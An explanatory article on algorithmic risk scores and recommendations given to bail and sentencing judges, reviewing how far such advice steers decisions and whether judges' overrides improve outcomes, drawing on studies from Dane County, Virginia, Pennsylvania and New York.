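# Algorithmic recommendations to human judges: how far they can steer decisions, and what steering costs in information

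## What does an algorithm do when it advises a judge?

An advisory algorithm gives a judge or other official a computed estimate or a suggested action, and that person makes the decision. In the United States, such advice is most familiar from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail. Courts also use it in sentencing and parole, and public agencies use it in child protection and immigration detention. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reports that about two thirds of the US counties in a 2019 survey used a pretrial risk tool.

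The research addresses two questions. Can whoever designs the advice use it to get the decisions they want, beyond informing the person who decides? If they do, does the advice still carry any information? Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, reduce the problem to its simplest form, in which an "algorithm" advises a "judge". "Judge" means any human who decides, in a courtroom or elsewhere, so the term also covers a child-protection screener with a risk score, who is in much the same position as a bail judge.

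### From a record to a decision

Suppose police arrest a man of thirty for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, he once served a jail sentence for a misdemeanor, and he has missed two court hearings in the past two years. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that predicts three things about a released person from nine facts about age, charges and criminal history: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. A member of staff looks up the facts and adds up points. The full scoring rules take four pages in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), and for this man the two main sums go like this:

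| Recorded fact | Points, failure to appear | Points, new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | not counted | 0 |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Two missed hearings in the past two years | 4 | 2 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | not counted | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |
| Score on the scale from 1 to 6 | 5 | 5 |

(The violence sum comes to two points. It takes four to raise the tool's "violence flag".)

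The two fives are risk scores, which are numbers or categories that estimate how likely a bad outcome is. The percentage each score corresponds to varies by place. At the sites where researchers developed and validated the PSA, people with a 5 for failure to appear had a 69% chance of coming to court, and people with a 5 for new arrest had a 55% chance of staying arrest-free.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that the PSA alone does not direct a judge to release or detain. Local policymakers have to write a grid that turns each pair of scores into a recommended action, and their grids differ. In the grid of Tuolumne County, California (2024), a pair of fives leads to release with court reminders, a monthly criminal record check and a monthly check-in. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the same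 pair leads to a detention hearing, with maximum supervision if the judge releases the defendant.

The comparison is a little unfair to New Orleans because the two grids serve slightly different purposes. Tuolumne's contains only levels of release. This follows the guide, which leaves detention out of the grid because the law determines who is eligible for it. Judges are supposed to consult the grid only after they have decided on release. But leaving detention out is also a choice, and New Orleans included it in its grid.

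A recommendation is the action that results from applying a chosen rule to a risk score. The rule adds a value judgment that the score does not contain. Suppose a defendant has a 20% risk of missing court, and the designer (the legislature, agency or developer that sets what the algorithm reports or recommends) considers a missed hearing three times as bad as jailing someone who would have turned up. Release then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and detention has one of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the algorithm recommends release. If a stricter designer considers a missed hearing nine times as bad, the expected harm of release rises to 1.8, and the algorithm recommends detention. In general, if a missed hearing is *k* times as bad as a needless detention, the cut-off is a risk of 1/(1 + *k*), which is 25% for the first designer and 10% for the second. Neither designer is mistaken about the defendant.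 *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on risk tools in court, accordingly treats the choice of cut-off as normative rather than empirical.

The hearing comes next. Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) tells New Orleans judges that the decision remains theirs, based on the circumstances of the case and their knowledge of the law. If the defence lawyer shows that the man missed both hearings while he was in hospital, the judge might release him with only court reminders. That would be an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation.

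### The tools, and how well they predict

Most courts use fairly simple algorithms. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for relating facts to the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most tools in use are of this older actuarial kind. The only working example of more advanced machine learning they could find was at Pennsylvania's parole board.

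COMPAS, the other well-known American tool, is a commercial product with more parts and less public documentation, though attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum. It has dozens of scales, including one for the risk of general reoffending and one for violent reoffending, and it reports them as deciles. Northpointe, the company that developed it, explains in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that a person with a 4 looks less risky than 60% of a comparison group and riskier than 30%. Scores of 1 to 4 are "low", 5 to 7 "moderate" and 8 to 10 "high". A COMPAS score is therefore a rank, not a probability, and a judge shouldn't read "high" as "will probably reoffend". Each agency also picks its own comparison group, so the same answers could produce a different decile at another agency.

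Researchers usually grade these tools by their AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen released person who missed court a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who appeared. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1. The six pretrial tools that Desmarais and colleagues reviewed, including PSA and COMPAS, had AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks seven in ten such pairs correctly.

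Researchers and reformers disagree about whether 0.70 is good. Desmarais and colleagues describe the validity of the tools as typically "good to excellent". The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that once promoted the tools and in 2020 called for their abolition, wrote of "very weak guesses about the future". *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) quotes that line to rebut it. The paper compares the tools with an unaided judge, who usually has a few minutes per case and biases of his or her own. Much of this disagreement seems to be about the choice of comparison, since 0.70 is poor next to perfect prediction but may be quite respectable next to a judge's quick reading of a file.

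The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool could rank people well and still double everyone's predicted risk, and then a 25% cut-off would detain people whose real risk was 13%. Recommendations therefore also need calibration, meaning that about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% do fail. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

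Some newer algorithmic advisers produce written text. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting an assistant from the company Learned Hand that runs on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that six judges and their research attorneys were using it, mainly in civil cases, to research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. Riverside County had a smaller trial, in which court attorneys used it mostly for research memos. The Los Angeles contract also allows the assistant to be used on criminal motions to suppress evidence and for relief after conviction. The court said it was testing on motions that judges had already decided, and that real use was months if not years away.

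One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously, worried that courts would take a machine's draft as their reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". With the PSA, a defence lawyer can look up the points and the local grid and see exactly which part of a recommendation comes from the score and which from policy. A draft ruling gives reasons, but it mixes estimates and value judgments in the same paragraph, with no published cut-off to look up.

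### What each side knows

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the algorithm's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. They write the judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for facts about the case that never reach the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* stands for noise. Noise is anything that sways a judge but is little help in predicting the risk, such as fatigue or the defendant's manner.

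*U* is the judge's private information, and there can be a lot of it. The PSA guide mentions the defendant's job, family and housing, and what prosecutors, defence lawyers, victims and witnesses tell the court. As an example of what the score misses, the guide notes that someone with no criminal history who is charged with a first-degree violent offence will score very low.

The algorithm's weights come from the outcomes of many past cases, and it applies them the same way every time. In Xu and Dean's model, it also uses more features of each case than the judge can take in. This gives the judge a reason to consider its recommendations even when its aims differ somewhat from the judge's.

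*U* and *ε* are hard to tell apart from outside. A departure from the recommendation looks the same in the data whether the judge made it because of a hospital stay or because of a bad night's sleep.

### Why a designer might want to steer

Steering means choosing what to recommend to change the judge's decision, not only to inform it. The case for steering starts with the noise in human decisions. Xu and Dean cite studies in which judges' sentences shifted with hot weather and with the recent losses of sports teams, and others in which judges mispredicted risk. They also imagine a loan manager who is unjustifiably lenient towards applicants of his own racial group. An algorithm that has learned this could offset the favouritism by recommending lower credit scores for that group.

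A designer may also want different decisions from the ones the judge wants. A legislature, for example, might want more or fewer people in jail than its judges do. This is misalignment, a difference between the decisions the designer and the judge would want if both knew the same facts. A more accurate score can correct a judge's error about risk, but it can't remove misalignment. The lenient and strict designers above would still disagree about the 20% defendant, however accurate the estimate.

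One objection is that the judge may have private information. Xu and Dean assume the judge has none, and acknowledge that some readers may find this hard to accept. If the judge does know things that the algorithm does not, some of what looks like bias from outside reflects that knowledge, and an algorithm that "corrects" it makes decisions worse. Misalignment between the judge and the designer also does not show that the designer has better values, and the judge, unlike the designer, has heard the defendant's side.

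Tuolumne County's written policy may already allow a mild form of steering. Pretrial staff there may raise most defendants by one release level if the charge is serious or violent, whatever the PSA score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises courts against such automatic "bump-ups" because they can undermine the tool's research basis. The judge can already see the charge, so the extra level adds pressure but little information. It also makes the level less informative, because Level 3 now includes both people whose scores put them there and people raised from Level 2, and a judge who saw only the level could not tell them apart.

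### Signals, beliefs and best responses

Economists model the algorithm's designer and the judge as players in a game to work out how far recommendations can steer the judge's decisions. One example is enough to explain the few ideas involved.

Of 100 defendants, 30 would miss court if released. An algorithm marks 34 of the 100 as "high", and 20 of those 34 would miss court. It marks the other 66 as "low", and 10 of them would miss court. The mark is a signal, which is something the judge can see that is correlated with something hidden, in this case whether the defendant would miss court. Before seeing the mark, the judge should put any defendant's risk at 30%. The judge should then update that belief to 20/34, or 59%, after "high" and to 10/66, or 15%, after "low".

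Now suppose the judge considers a missed hearing and a needless detention equally bad, which puts the judge's cut-off at 50%. The judge's best response, the action that best serves the judge's own aims given the judge's beliefs, is to detain people marked "high" and release those marked "low". The designer is stricter, with a cut-off of 10%, and wants even the "low" group detained. Suppose the designer quietly picks half of the "low" group at random and marks them "high" as well. Now 67 people are marked "high", and 25 of them would miss court.

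If the judge has not noticed the new rule, 67 people go to jail instead of 34. If the judge knows the rule, "high" means a risk of only 37%. That is below the judge's cut-off, so the judge releases everyone, including the 34 people he or she would have jailed if the marks had been honest.

The new mark is also less informative in an exact sense. Anyone who had the old marks could produce the new ones by tossing coins, but nobody could recover the old marks from the new. It follows that no judge, whatever his or her cut-off, can decide better on average with the new marks than with the old. (This holds for a judge who knows how the marks came about. Informativeness is always relative to such a reader.)

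An equilibrium is a pair of habits, one for reporting and one for deciding, where neither side would gain by changing only its own habit. In this example, it is not an equilibrium for the designer to mark people honestly and the judge to trust the marks, because the designer gains by marking more people "high". Nor is it an equilibrium if the designer pads the marks this way and the judge still trusts them, because a judge who knows about the padding does better to stop detaining people marked "high".

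## How far do risk scores and recommendations move judges' decisions?

The result in the example of the 100 defendants depended on the judge reacting to the algorithm's marks, and real judges may react less. Nearly all the field evidence comes from tools designed to inform judges. Most of it shows small average effects, although some of those averages combine larger shifts in opposite directions.

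A high rate of agreement between a judge and a tool is weak evidence of influence, because a judge who ignores every recommendation will still agree with the tool in the easy cases. To measure influence, researchers need to know how often the judge would have agreed without seeing the recommendation, which requires similar cases in which the judge didn't have one.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised field trial of a risk tool's effect on judges, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and court staff calculated PSA scores for all of them. The judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, the facts about age and criminal history behind them, and the action that the county's grid recommended.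 Prosecutors could not manipulate which cases got a printout, because only the clerk knew which number came next. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and time in the area.

The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person has to deposit before going home. Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 cases, one per person, from the first twelve months.

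Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's choices with the tool's recommendations in both groups. The counts are in the 2024 preprint of their paper:

| | Judge had no printout | Judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 195 | 162 |
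| Tool chose signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool 70% of the time without seeing its recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who had the recommendation, but the trial's own table gives it as the rate for those who did not. The printout raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so anything from about 2 to 10 points is plausible. Since the judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of unassisted cases, the printout removed roughly a fifth of those disagreements.

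It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment gets around part of it. Suppose the outcome is a missed hearing. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court, and researchers can count those. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have turned up anyway, and they can't count those. But the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would miss court on a signature bond. If the printout group has more false negatives, the judge must have set cash bail for correspondingly fewer of the people who would have missed court. It follows that

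change in false positives = change in cash bail + change in false negatives,

with each term a share of all cases. In Imai and colleagues' counts, cash bail went from 25.2% of cases without the printout to 25.6% with it, and false negatives from 23.1% to 23.3%. The share of false positives therefore rose by about 0.6 points, which is well within what chance would produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a more refined version of this comparison for missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests. They found no significant change in either kind of error, overall or within groups by race and sex.

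Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done alone. It decided no cases by itself in the trial, but staff had computed a recommendation for every case, so the researchers could put upper and lower bounds on its errors. The tool alone would have produced more false positives than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the printout. For violent arrests, they preferred the unaided judge to the tool if a needless cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a wrong signature bond. For missed hearings, the ratio had to be at least 1.63. Below those ratios, the data did not show which was better, and they did not prefer the tool at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

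This is partly a finding about the county's grid. The grid recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the unaided judge set it in 25%, and a more lenient grid could have used the same scores. (The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it for a decision in each case. It was harsher than the judge too.)

The judge's overall leniency barely changed, and by coincidence each group ended up with exactly 705 signature bonds. But the printout seems to have made the judge stricter where the tool recommended cash bail and more lenient where it recommended a signature bond, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. Each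 of these differences is only about twice its standard error, so the direction is more reliable than the size.

Imai and colleagues also found that the printout may have made the judge more lenient towards women at all risk levels and stricter towards men with high scores. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right for a subgroup result in a sample where only a fifth of the people were women.

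The 5.6 points could underestimate the tool's influence, because the same judge decided cases with and without a printout. After reading hundreds of printouts, a judge might start to apply the tool's criteria even in cases without one. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the printout in one case does not affect the decision in another. They cite evidence consistent with this, although a gradual change over months might be hard to detect.

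### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set out to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission then built a points-based risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, and courts used it statewide from July 2002. The commission set the cut-off to pick out the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk. For anyone below the cut-off, the judge saw a ticked box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", but was free to ignore the recommendation.

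Unlike the first tool, a second one, for sex offences, could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range. The increase was 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on which of three thresholds the score exceeded.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first compared people just above and just below the cut-offs. Two nonviolent defendants whose scores fall one point apart on either side of the cut-off have almost the same risk, but only the one below it gets the tick. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. At the first threshold of the sex-offence tool, people just above were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were 34% longer.

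Those jumps are good evidence that the recommendation affects judges' decisions, but they don't show why. The exact score was several pages behind the cover sheet, so a judge who looked only at the ticked box may have treated it as information about the defendant's risk. Another judge may have known the score and still felt safer following the state's recommendation.

To estimate the score's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed for eligible and ineligible defendants in the years around its adoption. For nonviolent offenders, they found no net change in the chance of incarceration or in sentence length, but sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest. Judges who received a recommendation to divert followed it in only 44% of cases.

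The commission had designed the tick to lower sentences and attached no advice to an empty box, but judges seem to have read an empty box as a reason for severity. For rape, the tool could only recommend longer sentences, yet after its adoption average sentences fell by about 24% and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges used low scores to justify leniency. The state achieved neither of its goals, which were to imprison fewer nonviolent offenders and to lengthen sentences for sex offenders.

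They also did not find robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of their explanation concerns age. Being under 30 added 13 points to the nonviolent score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only 9. Courts have long been more lenient with young people, on the view that they are less to blame. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. Adopting the tool still raised this group's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, though full compliance would have raised it by 15.

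This looks more like misalignment than error. The judges may have known that young defendants reoffend more often but thought it wrong to lock them up for that reason.

Among Virginia defendants without the tick, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones with the same score and guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant difference among those with the tick. They also found no statewide change in the racial gap after the tool arrived, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to those of white defendants. In the half of the sample where judges responded most to the tick, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to those of white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated Black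 and white defendants with the same score differently.

Use of the scores seems to have declined over the years, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them helpful. One judge told interviewers that using the scores was like going to psychics. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey in which only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent score.

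Two features of the setting make the estimates harder to interpret. Most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors had the score while they negotiated, so some of the apparent response by judges may be a response by prosecutors. Also, only about 70% of the defendants who appeared eligible had a score, so the before-and-after comparison includes many people without one.

The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), still concludes that judges responded but that neither public safety nor incarceration detectably improved. Its simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen, achieving at least part of what the legislature wanted, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

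### Advice that people ignore

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, introduced in July 2020, appears to have had no effect. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in the state, along with probation officers and current and former staff of its sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing", and even firm supporters of risk assessment disliked this one. The commission's early analysis also found no impact on sentencing.

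Pruss thinks the organisation around the tool explains more of this than the usual reasons given, that people distrust algorithms or fear for their own discretion. The tool suggested when a judge should order a pre-sentence investigation report, a background report on the defendant that might point towards an alternative to prison. It did not recommend a sentence. Counties already had their own norms about these reports and ordered them at very different rates. A judge who already orders one in every serious case has little use for the suggestion.

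The commission had also weakened the tool in response to criticism. It received more than 100 pieces of public testimony, most of them hostile and many about racial bias, and it removed the most controversial parts one by one. An early version displayed the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version displayed "Additional Information" if the risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in between. A judge who knew the rule and saw "Additional Information" could tell that the case was not typical, but not whether the risk was low or high. Pruss also found problems with how information about the tool reached judges.

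Pruss approached 86 judges, and the 15 who agreed to talk are a small sample. They probably knew more about risk tools than most judges, which makes their indifference more striking.

Public defenders were just as reluctant to use algorithmic predictions. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, including Stevenson (2026), gave them software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The defenders had said beforehand that they were keen, and tests showed that the software predicted sentences better than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not estimate its effect on sentencing. In interviews, lawyers said it was hard to change how they worked and doubted the benefit. Some did not trust an algorithm that lacked information they had, even where its predictions were better than theirs.

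Defenders argue for their clients and do not decide sentences, so this experiment provides little evidence about how a judge would weigh the same prediction. It is relevant, though, to the usual assumption in models of advice that the person reads the message. A court can put a printout in the file, as Dane County did, but lawyers will use optional software only if they find it worth their time.

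### Laboratory experiments and pooled estimates

In a laboratory, researchers can make sure that participants see the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), people who saw an algorithm's prediction changed their own in 7% of cases. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than a control group but clearly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, though its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

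Green and Chen's ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from Dane County, where the judge alone did better than the tool and the tool added nothing. The judge's private information may explain the difference. Participants in laboratory experiments usually get a short written description containing much the same facts that the algorithm uses, so they can add little but noise. A judge at a bail hearing also has the police account and hears from the lawyers. The laboratory results therefore don't show that judges lose accuracy whenever they depart from a score.

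The experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* test steering more directly, because some of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants judged legal cases from testimonies, some before and some after seeing the advice. When the advice was wrong, those who saw it first gave judgments further from what the testimonies indicated than those who judged first. Correct advice seemed to improve judgments in the first experiment, but the improvement was not statistically significant in the second, which had a larger, more varied sample and a finer scale. Wrong advice therefore had a clearer effect than correct advice, at least on people who had not yet judged the case.

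The largest estimates come from a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), who pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools in use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report its results as odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a court jails half its defendants, the odds of jail are 1, and a ratio of 0.63 would lower them to 0.63, a jailing rate of 39%. For reoffending, a ratio of 0.85 would lower a rate of 30% to about 27%.

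Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, though a fall from 50% to 39% would not be small if the estimate were reliable. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Many such studies compare a court before and after it adopts a tool. A court that adopts one in order to jail fewer people may well make other changes in the same year, and a simple comparison would attribute the whole drop in jailing to the tool. The Virginia study used a comparison group to address this problem, and found no drop in incarceration among nonviolent offenders.

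### Small averages and deliberate steering

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from studies like these that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is a fair summary of the average effects. They acknowledge that they found the studies by following citations, running targeted searches and relying on their own knowledge of the field, without attempting an exhaustive search. The good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States.

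The null result from Dane County concerns the judge's error rate. It does not show that the judge ignored the tool, and the agreement figures suggest otherwise. If the tool improves ten decisions and worsens ten others, the error rate does not change, even though twenty people have received a different decision.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also say the evidence should ease fears of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice when other information ought to count. That is a stronger conclusion than the studies support, because a judge who often overrides a tool can still defer to it in close cases. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases.

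Averages across judges can mislead in the same way. The American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* reprints a summary of another paper by Stevenson and Doleac. They found that risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration in either state, but that there was "tremendous variation across judges" in how closely they followed the tools. A designer who knew which judges respond, and in which cases, could influence decisions more than the average effect suggests.

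No court in these studies gave a designer that chance. Virginia comes closest, since the legislature had a goal and used recommendations to pursue it. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that a risk tool is unlikely to be an effective means of reform unless judges face some real penalty for deviating from it. But the commission chose one rule and mostly kept to it. It raised the cut-off by three points in 2004, which affected too few defendants for Stevenson and Doleac to evaluate. A designer intent on steering would have noticed that judges were treating an unticked box as a reason to be more severe, and would have changed which defendants had the box ticked.

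In the Dane County trial, staff gave the judge either the grid's recommendation or no recommendation. Where the grid recommended cash bail, giving the judge that recommendation raised the share of people who got cash bail from 43% to 52%. Measuring how far a designer could push the judge would also require knowing how many of those same people would get cash bail if the judge received a recommendation for a signature bond instead, and the trial did not test this.

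## When judges override the algorithm, do decisions get better?

Steering judges into agreeing with an algorithm loses little if they usually override it by mistake, but it discards what they know about the case if that knowledge is why they override it. Suppose a judge disagrees with the algorithm about 100 defendants, and the algorithm is right about 80 of them. Steering the judge into full agreement corrects 80 decisions and introduces 20 errors. If the algorithm is right about only 20, those numbers are reversed.

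Some overrides reflect only misalignment, which is a difference between the judge's cut-off and the tool's. A judge with a more lenient cut-off will override the tool even if their risk estimates are the same for every defendant. Researchers who want to know how well judges predict risk therefore have to separate misalignment from skill.

### Unseen outcomes and unstated aims

The selective labels problem is harder to deal with outside a randomised trial. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. The judge releases 80 of them, and 8 miss court. The tool would have released all 100, so its record depends on what the 20 jailed people would have done. The simplest assumption is that 10% of them would have missed court, the same rate as those released, which would give the tool 10 missed hearings in total. But if the judge jailed those 20 because of something in the police report, the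 true rate might be 40%, and the total would be 16. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty for AI advice in general, where the only data for testing a new way of making decisions come from the old way.

The other main problem, which researchers call omitted payoffs, is that a judge may care about things the tool doesn't predict. Suppose a judge releases a mother of small children with a 30% risk of missing court and jails a single man with a 25% risk. This looks like a mistake if we count only missed hearings, but the judge may have estimated both risks perfectly and given weight to the children. The problem is worse in sentencing, where judges legitimately consider blame and deterrence, as Virginia's judges seem to have done with young defendants. This is one reason most studies of judges' predictions use bail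 decisions, where the law allows fewer aims.

### What strict and lenient judges reveal about each other

In many courts, the judge a defendant gets depends on little more than who is on shift, so each judge sees a similar mix of people even though nobody set up an experiment. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. If one judge is stricter than another, the lenient judge's releases provide evidence about people the strict judge would have jailed.

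Suppose a strict judge releases 50 of 100 defendants, and 5 of them (10%) miss court. A lenient judge releases 75 of another 100, and 9 of them (12%) miss court. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 25 extra releases account for 4 extra missed hearings, a risk of 16%. Extending a straight line through the two judges' results to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate that 14% would miss court if everyone were released. This extrapolation is more believable if some judges release nearly everyone.

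Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in leniency to compare New York City's bail judges with a machine-learning model. They tried a range of assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. They estimated that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" mostly means missed court dates. The estimates come from simulating an algorithm that makes every decision, using cases from 2008 to 2013, and no judge saw the model's advice.

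Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges gave too much weight to the current charge: they tended to release high-risk people charged with something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from all levels of risk, not just the next-riskiest. A second model, which predicted what judges would usually decide, did better at reducing crime than the judges did. On balance, the judges' departures from their own habits seem to have made their decisions worse.

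Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that this comparison depends on strong assumptions, including that all the judges have the same aims and private information. Without any assumptions, the data could never prove a mistake, since a judge could always have had aims or information that researchers didn't know about. Rambachan makes the weaker assumption that some facts, such as past missed hearings, matter to a judge only as evidence of risk. This allows for judges who have almost any other aims, and even for judges who treat people differently by race.

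The test then looks for pairs of groups that a judge has ranked in the wrong order. Suppose that, among defendants of one race, 45% of those a judge released from one group missed court, while at most 30% of those the judge jailed from another group would have done so. The 30% limit comes from other judges' releases. The judge could have had fewer missed hearings by jailing some of the people released from the first group and releasing the same number of those jailed from the second. The judge's private information can't justify the ranking, because both figures are for people the judge released or jailed after using everything he or she knew.

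At least 20% of New York City's judges failed the test. This is a lower bound, because a judge can make many mistakes that the test can't prove. The failures came mainly from decisions about defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk, whom judges treated too similarly.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real overrides, unlike the New York studies, which compare judges with algorithms the judges never saw. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for a new arrest. The tool recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases.

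Judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The tool recommended release much more often, so slightly more than half of all overrides were still decisions to detain. The tool did influence judges, since their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

People whom judges released against the tool's advice missed court or were rearrested about 15 points more often than people released in line with it. That doesn't make the overrides mistakes, because a judge with a more lenient cut-off should be releasing riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how the tool would have done by releasing the 80% with the lowest scores:

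effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among an equal share of defendants with the lowest scores.

"Misconduct" means missing court or a new arrest. The effect is zero for a judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but prefers a different cut-off, positive for a judge who ranks people worse than the tool does, and negative for one who ranks them better. Angelova and colleagues estimated the second term by fitting a line across the judges and extending it to a release rate of 100%, and they did this separately for a series of cut-offs on the tool's scores. The method doesn't assume that lenient judges release everyone strict judges would.

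An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13.5% to 15.9%. That average effect is fairly precise, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random release is much less precise, with a standard error of 14 points.

Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges' other possible aims could explain the result. They found similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When they split the cases by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group. Concern for racial fairness didn't explain the result either, since judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial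 gaps in release.

Judges can have aims that such checks would miss. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Defendants presumably had not become riskier for those few weeks, so a judge's agreement with a tool can also depend on public scrutiny.

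### What the better judges did differently

An estimated 10% of the judges beat the tool. To find out how, Angelova and colleagues put judges with at least a 90% estimated chance of doing worse than the tool in a "low-skill" group and everyone else in a "high-skill" group. The "high-skill" label is loose, because it would include even a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse than the tool. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had 1.5 points less misconduct than the tool would have had, while the low-skill judges had 3.5 points more.

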